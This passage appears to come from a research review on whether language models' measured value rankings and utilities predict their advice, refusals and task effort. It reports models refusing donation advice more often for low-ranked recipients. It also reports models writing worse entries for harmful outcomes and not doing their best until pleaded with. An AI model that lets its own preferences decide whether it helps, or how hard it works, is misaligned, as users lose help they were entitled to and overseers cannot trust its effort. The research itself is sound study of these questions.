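This collapse does not prove that the strong priorities were illusory. The researchers dropped all neutral answers before ranking the values. The 16 values form 120 pairs, so a model that is neutral on 90% of them leaves only 12 comparisons, too few to connect all 16 values in one ranking, which takes at least 15. The correlation can then be low simply because so few comparisons remain. Even the correlation of 0.7 reflects only the order of the values, so the gaps between them could still be entirely different in the dilemmas.

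Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's own ranking into its instructions before giving it the dilemmas. If the ranking had summarised what guides the model's choices, this reminder should not have lowered the correlation, but it did for many models, including the Claude family.

### Advice, refusals and performance

Dilemmas are still hypothetical questions. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2026) tested whether five unnamed models' preferences showed in the help they gave simulated users. The researchers first measured the models' preferences over 72 possible donation recipients. Pairwise choices and direct rankings agreed closely, with rank correlations of 0.91 to 0.92.

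The models' preferences predicted their advice very well. Their recommendations correlated with their preferences at 0.94 to 0.98 when a user asked which of two recipients to support, and at 0.80 to 0.91 when a user asked how to divide $100,000. But asking which recipient a user should support is similar to asking which one the model prefers, so these figures show that answers are stable across related questions more than that preferences influence other behaviour.

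All five models refused to give donation advice more often when the question involved recipients they ranked low, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83. The models could be acting on their preferences, but controversial recipients might also both rank low and make models refuse to take sides. In three of the models, 27–30% of refusals about the least preferred recipients cited neutrality, compared with 1–2% for the most preferred.

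The models' preferences among recipients had little or no effect on the quality of their work. Slama and colleagues told the models that correct answers to reading questions would earn money for a particular recipient. Two models did slightly better for recipients they preferred, by less than one percentage point, one did slightly worse, and two showed no relationship. The study found no significant difference on tasks that required several steps with software tools, but it used only ten recipients and few tasks, so it could have missed a small one.

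The researchers kept the models' reasoning to a minimum, and they think the results probably reflect associations learned in training more than the pursuit of goals. They also suggest that training models to be helpful may override their preferences when a user needs a correct answer. If so, preferences might show up more in tasks where it is unclear what counts as helping.

### Preferred outcomes as incentives

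Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested directly whether a model works harder for an outcome it prefers. Like Mazeika and colleagues, they fitted Thurstone utilities to models' choices, using seven models and four domains. Three domains concerned lives saved, grouped by religion, nationality or animal species, and the fourth concerned political policies. The utilities predicted choices on pairs left out of the fit with a mean accuracy of 94.4% and a minimum of 88.9%.

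The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. For each comparison, the model wrote one entry for an outcome in the top third of its ranking and one for an outcome in the bottom third. Three other language models judged each of the 8,400 pairs in both orders without knowing which outcomes were at stake.

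The same set-up also measured the effect of other changes to the prompt:

| Comparison | How often the judges preferred the first entry | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| High-utility or low-utility outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Added plea for effort or none | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" or "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome or no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The preferred outcome had no reliable advantage in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, while the plea for effort helped in 25. The upper end of the interval for utility's effect is 3.6 percentage points above chance, less than a seventh of the plea's effect.

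The plea improved the writing, so the models had not been doing their best and were not behaving like an expected-utility maximiser with no reason to limit its effort. Such a maximiser might ignore the difference between the outcomes, because it would do its best for any outcome better than no funding, and its two entries would be equally good. Zhou and Ackerman also found no sign that the utility gaps were too small to matter, since pairs with larger gaps showed no larger effect. Letting the models reason before writing an essay made no difference either.

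Harmful outcomes made the models' entries worse, so the models did not simply overlook the promised outcome. It is unclear whether low utility explains the drop, because the researchers chose causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid and did not select them from each model's ranking. A useful follow-up would place these causes on the fitted utility scale and compare them with equally unpopular outcomes that training does not target. If only the harmful causes lowered quality, trained avoidance would explain the effect better than low utility.

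Zhou and Ackerman conclude that the fitted utilities are not desires that motivate a model. The evidence supports this conclusion for the models and writing tasks they tested. It does not show that the utilities would fail to predict a choice between two actions, because the models could only write better or worse. They also did not test the most advanced models of the time because of the cost.

### Separating preferences from imperfect play

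A utility function may also fail to predict a model's behaviour because something besides preferences affects that behaviour. In a game where players pay into a shared fund, a model may contribute because it cares about the other players, because it expects them to contribute in return, or because it misjudges the consequences. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) estimates these influences together. Its utility function includes a player's own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment. Other parameters let the player discount the future, look only one step ahead, repeat its last action or make random errors.

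Preferences estimated from 15 standard tests of social and environmental preferences did not consistently predict play in three such games. However, a model fitted to play in one game had some success predicting play in the others.

This suggests that choices made in a setting with competing goals predict behaviour in similar settings better than tests that isolate one goal at a time. It doesn't yet prove that the settings share a utility function, because the fitted model carries over habits, such as repeating the last action, as well as preferences, and the habits alone could improve prediction. Refitting the habits in each new game while holding the utility function fixed would show how much the preferences contribute.

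### A narrow disposition or a way of answering questionnaires

The instruments may measure a real but narrow disposition, such as a tendency to evaluate certain outcomes more favourably, which affects a model's advice but not its effort. Or they may measure how a model answers questionnaires, in which case the pattern should disappear when nothing in the task resembles a questionnaire.

Some of the model reasoning that Tak and colleagues published favours the questionnaire reading. Asked whether it preferred $20 or $30, Qwen3-8B wrote that an AI cannot receive money, that the user might be testing it, and that it would answer "Indifferent". It then answered "B", the $30. An analyst who saw only that answer would record an ordinary preference for more money. This is only one example, but it suggests how a sensible choice could come from a guess about the expected reply.

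The refusals and donation advice fit a narrow disposition more naturally, since both occur in ordinary use and nobody told the models to act on their preferences. Zhou and Ackerman's null result counts against treating the fitted utilities as goals, but not against a narrow disposition, because a respondent can judge one outcome better than another without working harder to bring it about. On balance, a narrow disposition explains more of the evidence for rankings. The case is much weaker for the sizes of utility gaps, because the shape of the ratings depended on how researchers asked for them and most tests of behaviour used only the order of the outcomes.

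Looking inside a model might help to distinguish between the readings. The forum post *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* proposes a criterion for a probe, a simple formula that predicts a model's preferences from its internal activations. If a change of context makes the model prefer other tasks, the probe's predictions should change too. A probe that tracks the model's evaluation should pass this test, but a probe may predict well only because it detects mathematics tasks, which the model usually picks, and that probe should fail. Passing would show that the model represents an evaluation, but not that the evaluation guides anything beyond its choice of task.

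The coding assistant in the earlier example had a utility of 0.95 for leaving a faulty program alone, on a scale where deleting it is 0 and repairing it is 1. A behavioural test could check whether, on a real program, the assistant attempts a risky repair only when it puts the chance of success above 95%, as that utility predicts. If it started attempting repairs at 60%, the 0.95 would describe only its answers to the gamble. No prompt would state the chance of success, so the analyst would need the assistant's own estimate. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, by Yamin, Tang and colleagues, uses this kind of design. They collect a model's probabilities along with its decisions, then fit the preferences that best explain them.
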